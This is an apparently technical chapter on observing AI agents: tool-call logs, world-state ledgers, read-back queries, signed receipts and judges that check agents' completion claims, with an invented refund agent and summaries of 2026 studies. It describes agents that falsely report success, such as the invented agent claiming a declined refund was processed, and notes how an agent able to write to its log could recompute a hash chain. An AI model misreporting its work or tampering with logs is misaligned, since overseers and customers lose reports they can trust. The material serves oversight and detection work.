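A gateway log for the invented refund agent might look like this. The harness adds the closing message, which is not a tool call. All seven records are from the same run, and I omitted the permission decisions to save space.

| ID | Time | Agent, step | Tool and arguments | Raw result | Outcome | Preceding event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:02 | refund, 1 | Start: read_order (order 7731) | – | – | – |
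| 2 | 10:00:03 | refund, 1 | End: read_order | Status 200; paid, $245 | Success | 1 |
| 3 | 10:00:06 | refund, 2 | Start: refund (order 7731, $245, request R-58) | – | – | 2 |
| 4 | 10:00:36 | refund, 2 | End: refund | No reply within 30 seconds | Unknown | 3 |
| 5 | 10:00:39 | refund, 3 | Start: send_email (customer, "We have refunded $245") | – | – | 4 |
| 6 | 10:00:40 | refund, 3 | End: send_email | Status 202; accepted for delivery | Success | 5 |
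| 7 | 10:00:43 | refund, 4 | Closing message: "I have processed the refund" | – | – | 6 |

The outcome in record 4 has to be "unknown". If the gateway wrote "failure", a rule that retries failed calls might send a second refund, and the customer could receive $490. If it wrote "success", nobody would have a reason to check the refund. A safe rule is to write "success" only when the reply matches the tool's documented success reply, "failure" only when the service explicitly rejects the request, and "unknown" in every other case.

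Anyone investigating the timeout can use the request number in record 3 to look up the request at the payment service. When the answer arrives, the gateway should add a new record and leave record 4 unchanged, because it was correct at the time.

### Facts and interpretations

"The refund succeeded" is an inference from the fact that the call returned status 200, and it is sometimes wrong. Status 200 means that a web server handled the request normally, but the reply may still contain the word "pending" or an error message from the payment system. Similarly, record 6 shows only that the mail service accepted the message, and the customer may not have received it.

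The outcome field is already an interpretation, because a rule turns the reply into one of three words. The raw result belongs beside it so that, if the rule turns out to be wrong, someone can correct it and work out the outcomes again. Wang and colleagues recommend labelling which parts of a record the software observed directly and which parts someone summarised or inferred, with a link back to the source.

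Someone reading a tool history can easily assume, wrongly, that an action was authorised. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that the history may show that the agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient or which policy allowed the message. If a refund needs a manager's approval, the approval needs its own record, taken from the system where the manager gave it.

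The agent's stated reasoning is worth logging because it can help explain why a run went wrong. In the study of planted files, agents expressed awareness of the risk somewhere in 46 of the 62 trajectories, far more often than in their final reports. But an agent writes its reasoning and its report from the same context, so if the refund agent writes "the refund went through" in both, the repetition is not evidence that it did.

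The reasoning may also be unavailable, since some model providers return it only in encrypted form, as Bühler and colleagues note. Wang and colleagues describe a tool called Watson that reconstructs likely reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. Reconstructed reasoning is a step further from anything the software observed than reasoning the model returns. A simple precaution is to store reasoning as a separate type of record that no rule may use to establish what happened in the world.

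### How logging goes wrong

An action that bypasses the capture point usually shows up as an effect without a matching call. For example, the payment service may list a refund that the gateway never handled, or an operating-system log may show a connection that is missing from the gateway's log. The best way to prevent this is to give the payment password only to the gateway, so that the agent can't issue a refund any other way.

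An empty log is ambiguous for a related reason. It may mean that nothing happened or that the recorder wasn't running. ExecWeave therefore records the state of its network collector, with separate values for "degraded", "unavailable" and "not sampled". (How much of an agent's activity the observer can see in total is a quantity that operators can measure.)

Subagents make it easy to log an action under the wrong parent. Two subagents may both act within half a second of a model reply, so AgentSight can't tell them apart by its time window. The log may then show a tool call from an agent that has no access to that tool or had already finished. Wang and colleagues found that existing systems often fail to preserve the links between agents. Agentao records each subagent's lifecycle events, and *SMCP* (2026), a proposed secure version of MCP, requires each log entry to identify the original caller,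 the end user and the chain of delegation between them.

Truncated outputs are harder to notice because the part that remains looks normal. Many results of exactly the same length strongly suggest that the recorder has a size limit, as does an agent correctly quoting a detail missing from the log. Truncation can mislead an evaluation, as when Wu's judge treated a cut made by the observer as a fault in the observed system. AgentLoupe flags truncation and lost bytes in its records. Any recorder that shortens results could make the cut visible by storing the full length and a hash of the whole output.

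Recording too much detail makes the log another place from which sensitive data can leak, because prompts and tool results can contain passwords, source code and customers' private messages. Signs of this problem include card numbers in the log and records kept past the company's own deletion date. *When Agents Act Unwatched* calls for logs to have a stated purpose, access by role and limits on retention. A company whose agent handles refunds might delete the customer's messages after a few weeks but keep the order number, amount and outcome for as long as a dispute is possible.

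A log that the agent can edit is not independent evidence. A common defence is a hash chain, in which each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. If someone changes record 4, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. But an agent that can write to the log could recalculate the whole chain, or delete the last few records and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. ExecWeave acknowledges this weakness for evidence stored in the same writable place as the file used to check it.

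The gateway can sign each record with a key that the agent can't reach, and store the latest hash on another machine. Tools can also sign their replies to help check claims. *Parallax* (2026) goes further and denies the agent's process even read access to the log. These measures don't prevent a trusted program from writing false records. Wu's own test suite added invented failures to the production history for about two months, and a hash chain would have preserved them like any other record.

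## Keeping an account of the world outside the agent

The refund agent's log doesn't show whether the customer received the money. To answer questions like that, the observer uses the log to build a world state, which can be as simple as a short table.

### Entries and the update rule

An entry is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the payment service accepted refund R-58". It needs six fields:

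- Entity: the thing the statement is about, under the identifier that its own system uses, such as order 7731.
- Attribute: the property in question, such as the amount paid.
- Value: what the statement claims that property to be, such as $245.
- Status: established true, established false or unknown.
- Evidence: the numbers of the log records behind the status.
- Time last confirmed: when a reply from the system of record last supported the status. Editing the row doesn't count.

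Each new record can change the table through a fixed rule:

Wₜ₊₁ = U(Wₜ, eₜ₊₁)

Here W is the table, e is the new record and U is the update function. For a tool with documented replies, U can be ordinary code that applies rules such as "when the order service returns an amount for an order, enter that amount and the record's number". The table then depends only on its starting contents and the log. If a rule is wrong, an engineer can correct it and replay the log to get the right table.

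In the invented refund run, record 2 shows that the customer paid $245. When the refund call starts in record 3, the observer creates an entry for refund R-58 with the status "unknown". The status is still unknown after the timeout in record 4. Record 6 shows that the mail service accepted the email. Record 7 is the agent's message that it has processed the refund. The observer stores this message as a claim and does not change the refund entry.

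### Why "unknown" needs its own status

The three statuses come from Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, a system for agents that check records against an organisation's requirements. A program separate from the agent keeps a ledger z of m yes-or-no conditions, each of them unknown (U), established true (T) or established false (F):

z ∈ {U, T, F}ᵐ

Every condition starts at U (unknown). Before the first check, the program sets which combinations of conditions justify each conclusion. Suppose a company accepts a report of a software vulnerability if it has a description and also has either a severity rating with a reviewed advisory or a link to a published advisory. The agent finds that nobody has reviewed the advisory, so that condition becomes false and rules out the first option. The link condition is still unknown, so the program doesn't accept the report yet and directs the agent to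 check the link.

An observer with only two statuses would have to treat the link as either missing or present. The refund agent's timeout poses the same problem, because a refund marked "unknown" needs a query, while one marked "false" may need to be issued again.

Khosravi and Huo tested PRIME on 480 tasks built from public records. An agent that could see both the requirements and the ledger still reported unjustified conclusions in 26.7% of tasks. In 67 cases, the ledger already contained a failed check on every route to the conclusion. When the program rejected any conclusion the ledger didn't support, the rate fell to zero.

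The zero follows from the design, because the benchmark scored PRIME against the same requirements that determined what it could report. A second test is more informative because an independent tracker supplied the right answers. A model wrote the requirements from a US regulation on reporting clinical trials, and PRIME overstated its conclusion for 3.2% of 600 trial registrations. The requirements had left out a certification that can extend the reporting deadline, and trials with that certification accounted for 55 of 70 such errors in a larger scripted run with the same requirements. "Established true" therefore means only that the recorded evidence satisfies the requirements, which can be wrong.

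PRIME's full version has a fourth status for conditions on which observations disagree. An observer with three statuses can mark these conditions as unknown and keep both records as evidence, but it should first check when each observation was made. The records PRIME checks stay the same during a review, whereas an order can change between two readings, so both can be correct. A newer reading from the same source should normally replace the older one, but two sources that disagree about the same moment are in real conflict.

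### What the task still requires

A table of facts doesn't show whether the work is finished, so the observer also keeps a list of open obligations. An obligation is something the task still requires, together with the entry that would close it. The refund task has two:

- The payment service must accept a $245 refund for order 7731.
- The agent must send a confirmation after that acceptance.

The email in record 6 does not close the second obligation, because the agent sent it before anyone knew that the service had accepted the refund.

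*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of unfinished work. An epistemic gap is something the agent still has to find out, and an achievement gap is something it still has to bring about. After the timeout, the refund agent has an epistemic gap because it doesn't know whether the refund went through, and this becomes an achievement gap only if a query shows that the refund failed. An obligation list can record which kind of gap it is by marking the next step "query" or "act".

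The list of requirements should exist before the work begins. PRIME sets its requirements without looking at the records under review, so a model can't drop one because its check failed. Listing what is missing also helps the agent finish. When PRIME only refused unsupported conclusions, agents often stopped early, and their average score for justified conclusions was 30.1 out of 100. Directing them to the missing checks raised the score to 45.5, and letting the program run the remaining checks raised it to 59.2, the maximum possible on those tasks.

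### Asking the system of record again

Many entries in the account stay unknown until someone checks them. A read-back is a fresh query to the system of record that checks whether a change took effect. In an example from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), an agent had to turn on "Do Not Disturb" in Ubuntu, but the screenshots of its run didn't show whether the setting was on. A verifying agent opened the system menu, ran several shell commands and found that the mode was still off.

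An observer should query the stored data where possible, since different data can look the same on screen. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240, which may contain a formula or a typed number. Its system for desktop work includes a separate model, called the "finish gate", that checks the saved result when the main agent declares the task finished. The gate receives the user's instruction and the means to inspect the machine, but not the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, and its editing tools are blocked. If the result falls short of the instruction, the gate sends the agent back to work, up to three times.

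In one run, the agent had to import 14 calendar events. A file in the Downloads folder contained all of them, but the gate read the calendar's own store and found eight.

Yang and colleagues also ran their system without the gate. On 108 long desktop tasks, it fully succeeded on 26.9% with the gate and 23.1% without it, a difference of about four tasks. The gate passed 28 of the 29 successful runs, but it also passed 68 of the 76 imperfect runs that reached it. By the researchers' count, a better check of the saved files could have caught 14 of those 68. Most of the others had wrong values or faulty reasoning. When the gate misread a source in the same way as the agent, it got the same wrong figure.

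A read-back is much stronger when the system of record holds the answer directly, as a payment service does. This is the observer's table for the refund run just after the agent's closing message:

| Entity | Attribute | Value | Status | Evidence | Last confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 7731 | Amount paid | $245 | Established true | Record 2 | 10:00:03 |
| Refund R-58 ($245, order 7731) | Payment service's decision | Accepted | Unknown | Records 3, 4 | Never |
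| Confirmation email | Mail service's decision | Accepted for delivery | Established true | Record 6 | 10:00:40 |

At 10:01:10, the observer asks the payment service about request R-58. The log gains record 8 for the start of the query and record 9 for the reply: "Status 200; R-58 declined; no money moved." The table becomes:

| Entity | Attribute | Value | Status | Evidence | Last confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
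| Order 7731 | Amount paid | $245 | Established true | Record 2 | 10:00:03 |
| Refund R-58 ($245, order 7731) | Payment service's decision | Accepted | Established false | Record 9 | 10:01:11 |
| Confirmation email | Mail service's decision | Accepted for delivery | Established true | Record 6 | 10:00:40 |

Both obligations remain open, but the first now requires an action instead of a query. The customer has received an email about a refund that was never issued.

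If the service had replied that it had no record of request R-58, the entry should still have stayed unknown for a while, because the request could have been delayed and might still arrive. If the agent sent a second refund in the meantime, the refund would then be paid twice.

### StructAgent

*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the world state to control the whole run. The system splits desktop work among a planner, which chooses the next subgoal; an actor, which clicks, types and runs commands; and a verifier. All three are language models that read the same state. When the planner or the actor reports that something is complete, the system treats the report as a proposal that only the verifier can commit.

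The state has three parts: current requirements, useful values such as file paths and web addresses, and verified evidence. Each requirement rᵢ has a status σᵢ, which is pending, verified or invalidated. These correspond closely to unknown, established true and established false. After the verifier's decision dₜ, the status changes as follows:

- σᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = verified, if dₜ verifies rᵢ
- σᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = invalidated, if dₜ invalidates rᵢ
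- σᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = σᵢ,ₜ, otherwise

A run goes through these steps:

1. A model reads the user's instruction and the first screen and writes a short list of required outcomes. An outcome belongs on the list only if losing it would force the agent to redo other work, so "the menu is open" does not qualify.
2. The planner picks a subgoal and the actor attempts it.
3. The verifier examines the screen and recent actions. If they can't settle the matter, it may request one read-only probe from a fixed set, such as searching a file for some text, reading spreadsheet cells or comparing the browser's address.
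4. Software checks that the request is valid and runs it. A clear yes or no overrides the verifier's reading of the screen. If the probe is inconclusive, that reading stands.
5. The outcome becomes verified only if the verifier explicitly finds that it holds. If the verifier is uncertain, the status stays as it was.

In one task, the actor appeared to export an image from a document to use as the desktop wallpaper. The verifier found no such file and left the subgoal pending. The agent then tried another way. The planner moved on to setting the wallpaper only after a shell command found the extracted image on disk.

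A final auditor reviews the claim that the whole task is done. It receives the user's instruction and the raw evidence, but not the planner's reasoning, and is prompted to try to refute the claim. In one task, the agent had to enter the host cities of 21 machine-learning conferences in a spreadsheet. It declared the task finished after eight, the auditor rejected the claim, and the agent then filled in all 21.

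The verifier and the auditor run on the same model as the actor by default. They differ from the actor in the evidence they can request, and only they can change a status.

The main benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, consists of tasks in real desktop applications, and programs score the results. Wu and colleagues also ran three earlier agent frameworks on the two smaller models. The figures are success rates:

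| Model | Model alone | Best earlier framework | StructAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0% | 43.3% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.6% | 60.2% | 62.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 75.2% | Not run | 78.9% |

StructAgent scored much higher than the model alone, but earlier frameworks achieved most of that gain without a state that only a verifier can change. StructAgent beat the best of them by 3.6 points with one model and 2.0 with the other. Each task was attempted only once, so gaps of that size could be due to chance. On web tasks graded by a model judge, its lead was only 1.3 and 0.6 points.

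No ablation removes the state or the verifier, so the benchmark scores don't show how much either contributes. The closest thing to an ablation of the whole system comes from a Minecraft version, where the verifier checks the player's inventory. Changing how the planner looked up recipes raised success on 17 iron-making tasks from 0 to 11. The verifier worked the same way in both conditions, so this comparison measures the planner's memory.

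A separate test compares StructAgent's structured verifier with one that uses only screenshots, on 354 finished runs by the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The structured verifier accepted 81% of the successful runs, and the screenshot-only verifier accepted 67%. The F1 score, which combines this share with the share of accepted runs that were successful, was 0.76 for the structured verifier and 0.70 for the screenshot-only one.

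These figures also allow an estimate of how often an accepted run was sound. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two shares, so

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1)

where R is the share of successful runs accepted and P is the share of accepted runs that had succeeded. This gives about 0.73 for the visual verifier and 0.72 for the structured one. More than a quarter of the completions that either verifier accepted were therefore false. The structured evidence mostly rescued good work that looked unfinished on screen. Anyone who wants an observer to catch false success should find that disappointing.

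The researchers also reviewed 100 intermediate cases in which the two verifiers disagreed. The structured verifier was right in 63, the visual one in 31, and 6 were unclear. Structured checks did better when the evidence was in files, command output or an application's internal state. They did worse when a probe returned old information or matched something that only resembled the goal. The researchers conclude that a verifier should prefer reliable structured checks and keep the screenshot as a cross-check, which seems right given how often the visual verifier was correct.

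Structured evidence was often available for work in a code editor or the operating system. It was often missing for spreadsheets, documents, slides and several browser and email tasks, where success depended on layout or on what the interface showed. Yet StructAgent's largest gains over the model alone were in office applications, from 26.1% to 71.7% with the 27-billion-parameter model. The researchers credit the lasting, checkable state of office files, but this explanation is less secure because they also found that the verifier still relied heavily on the screen in those applications.

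An audit of 83 failed runs attributed 30% to the verifier, 30% to the planner, 33% to the actor and 7% to the environment. The most common single type of failure was a mistake in verifying the state, where the verifier accepted weak evidence, missed a condition that already held, or did not detect that later actions had undone earlier progress.

### State that the agent keeps for its own use

Much of the work on explicit state aims instead to help an agent remember a long task. In *Beyond Memory* (Luo and colleagues), the agent maintains an explicit belief state covering the entities in the task, their conditions and relations, and the gaps that remain. In *CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a few lines about what it has done, what remains open and what comes next, while separate software selects exact details from earlier tool results.

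FlowState, from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlowState*, stores the user's preferences, facts from tools and the agent's own judgements as linked notes, with references to the raw tool results. In their illustration, an agent books hotel A for $200, and hotel B later drops to $160. The note about the booking leads back to A's $80 cancellation fee, so the agent can see that switching would cost $240 and keeps A. On τ³-Bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, FlowState raised the average pass rate by 13.95 percentage points over the same model with its full history in context. (It also used fewer tokens.)

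That is a substantial gain, and an operator may want it even without an observer. But a false entry stays in these notes, as it does in any memory the agent writes itself. The belief-state system guards against this with a checker that looks for contradictions, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed, and for statements that the evidence doesn't support. This may well improve the notes, but the checker only reports problems to the agent, which still decides how to revise its belief.

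An accurate state isn't enough for supervision if the agent is free to ignore it. The agent in PRIME reached 67 contradicted conclusions even though it could read a correct ledger. Supervision also requires something other than the agent to control what enters the state and compare the agent's claims with it. The agent can still keep its own notes and read the observer's table, provided that it can't write to the table.

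### How entries go wrong

An entry that is correct when the observer writes it can later become wrong. In StructAgent, for example, a verified requirement stays verified until something invalidates it. If the agent saves a file at step 10 and overwrites it at step 20, the status changes only if the verifier checks the file again. An observer can reduce this risk by giving each attribute a lifetime, after which the status reverts to unknown but the old value stays visible. It can also reset an entry whenever a later call involves the same entity. The source of an entry may also be out of date. In one StateAct run, the gate rebuilt the status of 40 sales leads and found that the agent had taken one lead's status from a record that a newer email had superseded.

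The calendar case shows a different fault, accurate evidence about the wrong thing. The file in Downloads did contain 14 events, but the task concerned the calendar. The same fault can occur with the refund agent when a customer has two orders, since a genuine refund on one could be taken as proof of a refund on the other. Names and amounts are poor keys because they repeat. The update function should match the order or request number in the raw reply with the entry's identifier and leave the entry unknown if the number is missing.

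Tools often confirm a request without reporting what it changed. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) study this problem in office workflows in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*. A successful reply may omit the resulting values, and the omitted fields may have changed. In their example, assigning equipment to an employee also changes the equipment's priority, but the reply doesn't include this change. A later transfer then breaks company policy, although it looks acceptable given everything the agent has seen.

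An observer can catch such changes by reading back the affected fields if it can identify them. Gao and colleagues' system therefore lists known side effects, each with the action that triggers it and the conditions under which it applies. A model proposes new side effects based on puzzling runs and tests them in a fresh copy of the environment before they go on the list. An operator who only suspects a side effect can use a simpler rule that marks the affected entry as unknown after the action.

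People and other agents also change the world the agent works in. A colleague may refund order 7731 by hand while the agent is still waiting for a reply, and that refund won't appear in the gateway's log. The observer can subscribe to the payment service's notifications and add them to the log as events. It should also reread the order just before any consequential step, though the order could still change between the two. The safest remedy is a conditional request, such as "refund $245 only if nobody has refunded this order yet", if the payment service supports one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents store state, describes Atomix, a system for several agents working on shared data. Atomix records what each operation read and changed, and commits a change only when no earlier conflicting work can still arrive.

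Finally, the update function may be a language model, as it is in the system for office workflows. This is sometimes unavoidable, because ordinary code can't extract a promise from a customer's email. But the model can misread the email, and the error then carries over to every rule that uses the table. In a PRIME experiment with 240 tasks, a model judged passages of text, and 10.1% of the judgments that entered the ledger were wrong. Requiring a second judgment to agree reduced this to 2.7%, but it added an average of 1.2 model calls per task and slightly lowered the score for justified conclusions, from 57.5 to 55.1.

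Code should therefore read structured replies, and a model should handle only free text. Entries from a model need a label and a link to the passage they are based on, like the inferred parts of a log record. A second judgment is probably worth the small loss for an entry that could release money.

### How much to model

Every entry needs a source, an update rule and a lifetime, and each of these can fail, so a complete model of the shop would be a lot of work to maintain and wrong in many places. In *Beyond Memory*, the agent keeps only records that can affect which actions are possible, how to assess the outcome or whether it has reached the goal. An observer can be stricter and keep only what it needs to check the agent's claims and evaluate its own triggers.

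The easiest way to find those entries is to work backwards from the agent's claims and the observer's triggers. The refund agent claims that it refunded a certain amount and told the customer. A trigger might stop any refund larger than the original payment. To check the claims and apply the trigger, the observer needs to know the amount paid, whether the payment service accepted each refund request, and whether the mail service accepted the email. It doesn't need the customer's address, the contents of the parcel or the agent's opinion of the complaint.

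The list will change as the agent's behaviour does. If the agent starts telling customers that the money will arrive by Friday, the observer needs an entry for the expected date and a source for it. If the payment service doesn't supply a date, the entry stays unknown, and the operator learns that the agent is making a promise it has no grounds for.

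## Checking the agent's claims against the evidence

An agent's report may contain several true statements along with a promise that the money will arrive by Friday. The observer therefore has to check each claim separately against the log and the world state.

### From a report to a verdict

The check has five steps:

1. Extract the claims. "I refunded the customer and sent a confirmation" contains two, and either could be false on its own. The observer writes down the entity, attribute and value of each, in the same form as the entries in its world state.
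2. Classify each claim by the evidence it needs. A claim may report the direct result of a tool call, draw an inference from such results, cite an outside source, or state that something is absent. Some claims, such as a guess about a customer's mood, have no evidence behind them.
3. Find the relevant record, using the order or request number.
4. Compare the claim with that record.
5. Return a verdict. A claim is supported if the evidence establishes it, contradicted if the evidence establishes that it is false, and unsupported in every other case.

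| Type of claim | Supported when | Contradicted when |
|---|---|---|
| Direct result | A record for the same entity shows the claimed value | The record shows a different value or a failure |
| Inference | Records support every premise, and the conclusion follows | A record conflicts with the conclusion |
| Outside source | The agent opened the source, and its text supports the claim | The source states something else |
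| Absence | A query covering everything the claim covers came back empty | Any matching record exists |
| No evidence | Never, until someone finds evidence | Evidence turns up against it |

The rule for claims that something is absent is easy to get wrong, because an empty result means only that one query found nothing. If the agent searched the wrong order or read only the first page of a long list, it may have missed an earlier refund.

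Suppose the invented refund agent had written a longer closing message in record 7: "I have refunded $245 and emailed the customer. There were no earlier refunds on this order. Nothing more needs doing. Under our policy the money arrives within five days, and I expect the customer will be pleased." The observer can check this message when the agent sends it and again after the payment service responds to the read-back.

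| Claim | Type | Evidence | At 10:00:43 | At 10:01:11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refunded $245 | Direct result | Records 3 and 4, later 9 | Unsupported | Contradicted |
| The agent emailed the customer | Direct result | Record 6 | Supported | Supported |
| The order had no earlier refunds | Absence | No query for refunds | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Nothing more needs doing | Inference | Depends on the refund | Unsupported | Contradicted |
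| The money arrives within five days | Outside source | The agent never opened the policy | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The customer will be pleased | No evidence | None | Unsupported | Unsupported |

If the payment service had accepted R-58, the first claim would have become supported at 10:01:11. The agent would still have been guessing, because it had no grounds for the claim when it wrote the message. An operator who wants to know how honestly an agent reports should keep the earlier verdict as well as the later one.

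Extraction is usually the least reliable step. Operators can avoid much of it by making the agent finish by filling in a form that ordinary code can read, with fields for the order number, the amount and the outcome. Extracting claims from free text requires a model, which should back each claim with a word-for-word quotation, as Wu's judge does. The observer should also check what the agent tells other people, as in the customer email in record 5.

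### Signed receipts

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that automates much of this check by comparing the agent's claims with records of its tool calls. Its classes of claim match the five types above, plus one for comparisons, and come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which sorts knowledge by its source. Basu objects to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that can show that a particular model produced a particular output, because they take minutes per query and a model can run correctly but still write a false sentence.

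The software that carries out the tool calls writes a receipt for each one. A receipt holds an identifier, the tool's name, a hash of the input, a hash of the raw output, the number of results, a few extracted facts (such as an email's sender and subject), the time, the duration and a signature. The signature is an HMAC, a short code computed from a text and a secret key. The agent's model doesn't have the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never took place. Basu prints the formula as:

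signature = HMAC-SHA256(id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash | timestamp_ms, SECRET_KEY)

Basu's printed formula leaves the result count and the extracted facts out of the signed text, so anyone able to edit the stored receipts could change "3 emails" to "5 emails" and the signature would still match. This contradicts Basu's claim that changing the count invalidates the signature. The output hash helps only if someone has kept the raw output and can recount the results from it. The working code may sign more than the printed listing shows. If it doesn't, adding the two fields to the signed text would fix the problem.

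The whole protocol has six stages:

1. The user makes a request, such as "check my email for messages from Alice".
2. The software runs the tool and writes a signed receipt.
3. The model receives the request, the raw output and the receipt's identifier, along with an instruction to label its own claims.
4. The model writes its answer and tags each claim with a type and the receipt it relies on.
5. A verification program checks each claim. For a direct result, it looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the count and the facts. For an absence, it requires a result count of zero.
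6. The user sees the answer with a trust level, from "fully verified" down to "ungrounded".

The checks in stage 5 are weaker for the other types of claim. If the agent infers that Alice is stressed, the program confirms only that emails from Alice exist. If the agent cites a website, the program confirms that the agent fetched the page but doesn't check whether the page supports the claim.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 simulated responses in four languages. Six hundred had no errors, and the other 1,200 each contained one of six kinds of error, with 200 responses for each kind.

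| Injected error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% |
| False claim that nothing was found | 91.3% |
| Source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The check added less than 15 milliseconds per response and flagged 4% of the responses without errors. The best comparison method, a classifier that uses features of the response, caught 68% of the errors.

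Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, which matches the average of the four languages, but the six rates in the table average 87%. The two averages should be equal because both cover the same 1,200 responses, split into equal groups. The difference is small, but it makes the exact percentages less trustworthy.

NabaOS's 5.8% miss rate on invented tool calls is also odd, since looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail. The misses probably come from misreading the claim. Basu reports, for example, that Chinese number formats sometimes caused errors when comparing counts.

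These rates may not carry over to real agents, because Basu created the errors by editing correct answers, for instance by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". Real mistakes can be much subtler, such as a paraphrase that slightly changes a message's meaning.

The other main limit is that the agent tags its own claims. Depending on the model, 85% to 92% of responses included the tags, and NabaOS treats the rest as ungrounded. A model could also tag every guess as a direct result. NabaOS can catch invented calls, wrong counts and false claims of absence without tags, but it needs them to separate inference from fact. An observer that classifies the claims itself doesn't rely on the agent's honesty, though it may misclassify some.

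Basu also found that 71.2% of the claims NabaOS marked as ungrounded were correct, so "unsupported" should not be read as "false". Of the claims marked as fully verified, 98.7% were correct, and most of the exceptions came from tools that had returned wrong data.

Receipts would not have settled the refund. The refund call returned nothing, so its receipt would hold no fact to compare with the claim.

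### How well judges and classifiers find false success

Naturally occurring errors are a harder test than errors introduced by editing. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked for false success in agent runs on two public benchmarks.

The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service and uses a program to compare the final database with the correct one. Advani collected 9,876 runs from eight model families and sorted the failures by how the agent described the outcome.

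| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Admitted failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the failures. The 616 false successes were about 6% of all runs. Their share of failures varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

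In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check the system's state. This may discourage the agent from making false claims, but Advani treats that only as a hypothesis, because only one domain worked this way and it had just 15 false successes.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, has coding agents carry out tasks in personal apps such as email and payments. The agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so the labels don't depend on the wording of a message. Advani left out some agent designs because they always wrote "success". In 75.8% of the remaining 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had written "success". The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are several generations old, so this rate is a poor guide to current agents.

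Advani then asked five model judges whether the agent in each of 295 tau2-bench runs had completed its task. Some prompts included a checklist, some left out the agent's closing message, and some told the judge to go through the run step by step. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5. The best score was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message. The same model scored 0.576 when it could read the message, so the message's confident wording seems to have misled it.

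Small classifiers that count words and word pairs did better. A typical one scored 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks absent from its training data. On AppWorld, where the classifier read the sequence of app requests, it scored 0.95. Each prediction took about one millisecond, while a judge took about four seconds.

The classifier's score of 0.95 on Advani's AppWorld data doesn't show that it can tell false successes from real ones, which an observer needs to do. The data contain no successful runs, so the classifier only separated agents that wrote "success" from agents that wrote "fail", and an observer can read that directly from the status field.

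The AppWorld scores for judges have the same problem. Every run in that test had failed, so the right verdict was always "not completed". Advani counts the best judge's score of 0.54 as a failure, but a perfect judge would have given both groups the same verdict and scored about 0.5.

The tau2-bench comparison does include real successes, but its labels depend partly on wording. A program labelled a failed run a false success if its closing message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "all set" and no admission such as "I cannot". A human reader agreed with 91.5% of a sample of 200 labels, so the labels are fairly good. But because only failed runs went through this filter, every false success contains a completion phrase, while a real success may not. A classifier could therefore score better by learning the phrases.

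Advani tried to rule this out. Removing 30 of the strongest trigger words lowered the score by only 0.001, and a classifier that never saw the closing message still reached 0.924, so the phrases are unlikely to explain the whole score. But the scores are close to those for random splits, where runs of the same task appear in both training and test data, so the classifier may have learned which tasks agents tend to fail. Advani gives no score for new tasks without the closing message.

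Another test suggests that the classifier has not learned to recognise false success in general. GPT-4o took 50 runs in which the agent had admitted failure and rewrote the closing messages as confident claims of completion, which turned the runs into false successes. The classifier changed its verdict to "false success" for only 10 of these runs.

Advani also reports that, when an operator reviews 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. The reported precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and 45% of the judge's. At that 45% rate, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes. The difference in failure rates doesn't distort the AUROC comparison, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are.

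The judges could read the transcripts but could not query the final database. This limit does not fully explain their poor results, because Advani also gave three of them the full task specification, including the list of expected actions, and the best score was 0.632. The transcripts already contained the tool calls, which a careful reader could have compared with the expected actions, so these judges apparently made poor use of the evidence they had.

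The study is therefore good evidence against asking a model of that generation for one overall verdict on a transcript. It doesn't test a judge that can query the system of record, or one that receives a single claim along with the record that should support it.

Advani recommends using classifiers to choose which runs need a closer look, and checking the environment directly when the stakes are high. That seems sensible for an operator with enough labelled runs. When Advani trained a classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised it to 0.83.

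### Claims that no simple rule can settle

Suppose an agent claims that its report attributes February's overspending to one-off Amazon purchases. No single field can confirm this, so the checker has to read and interpret the report. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that lets a model do this but requires it to link every finding to a source.

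Sauron receives a list of criteria that the agent's work should meet. One model, the investigator, searches the trajectory and the final state through small queries. It submits each finding in the form

a = (x, t, ℓ)

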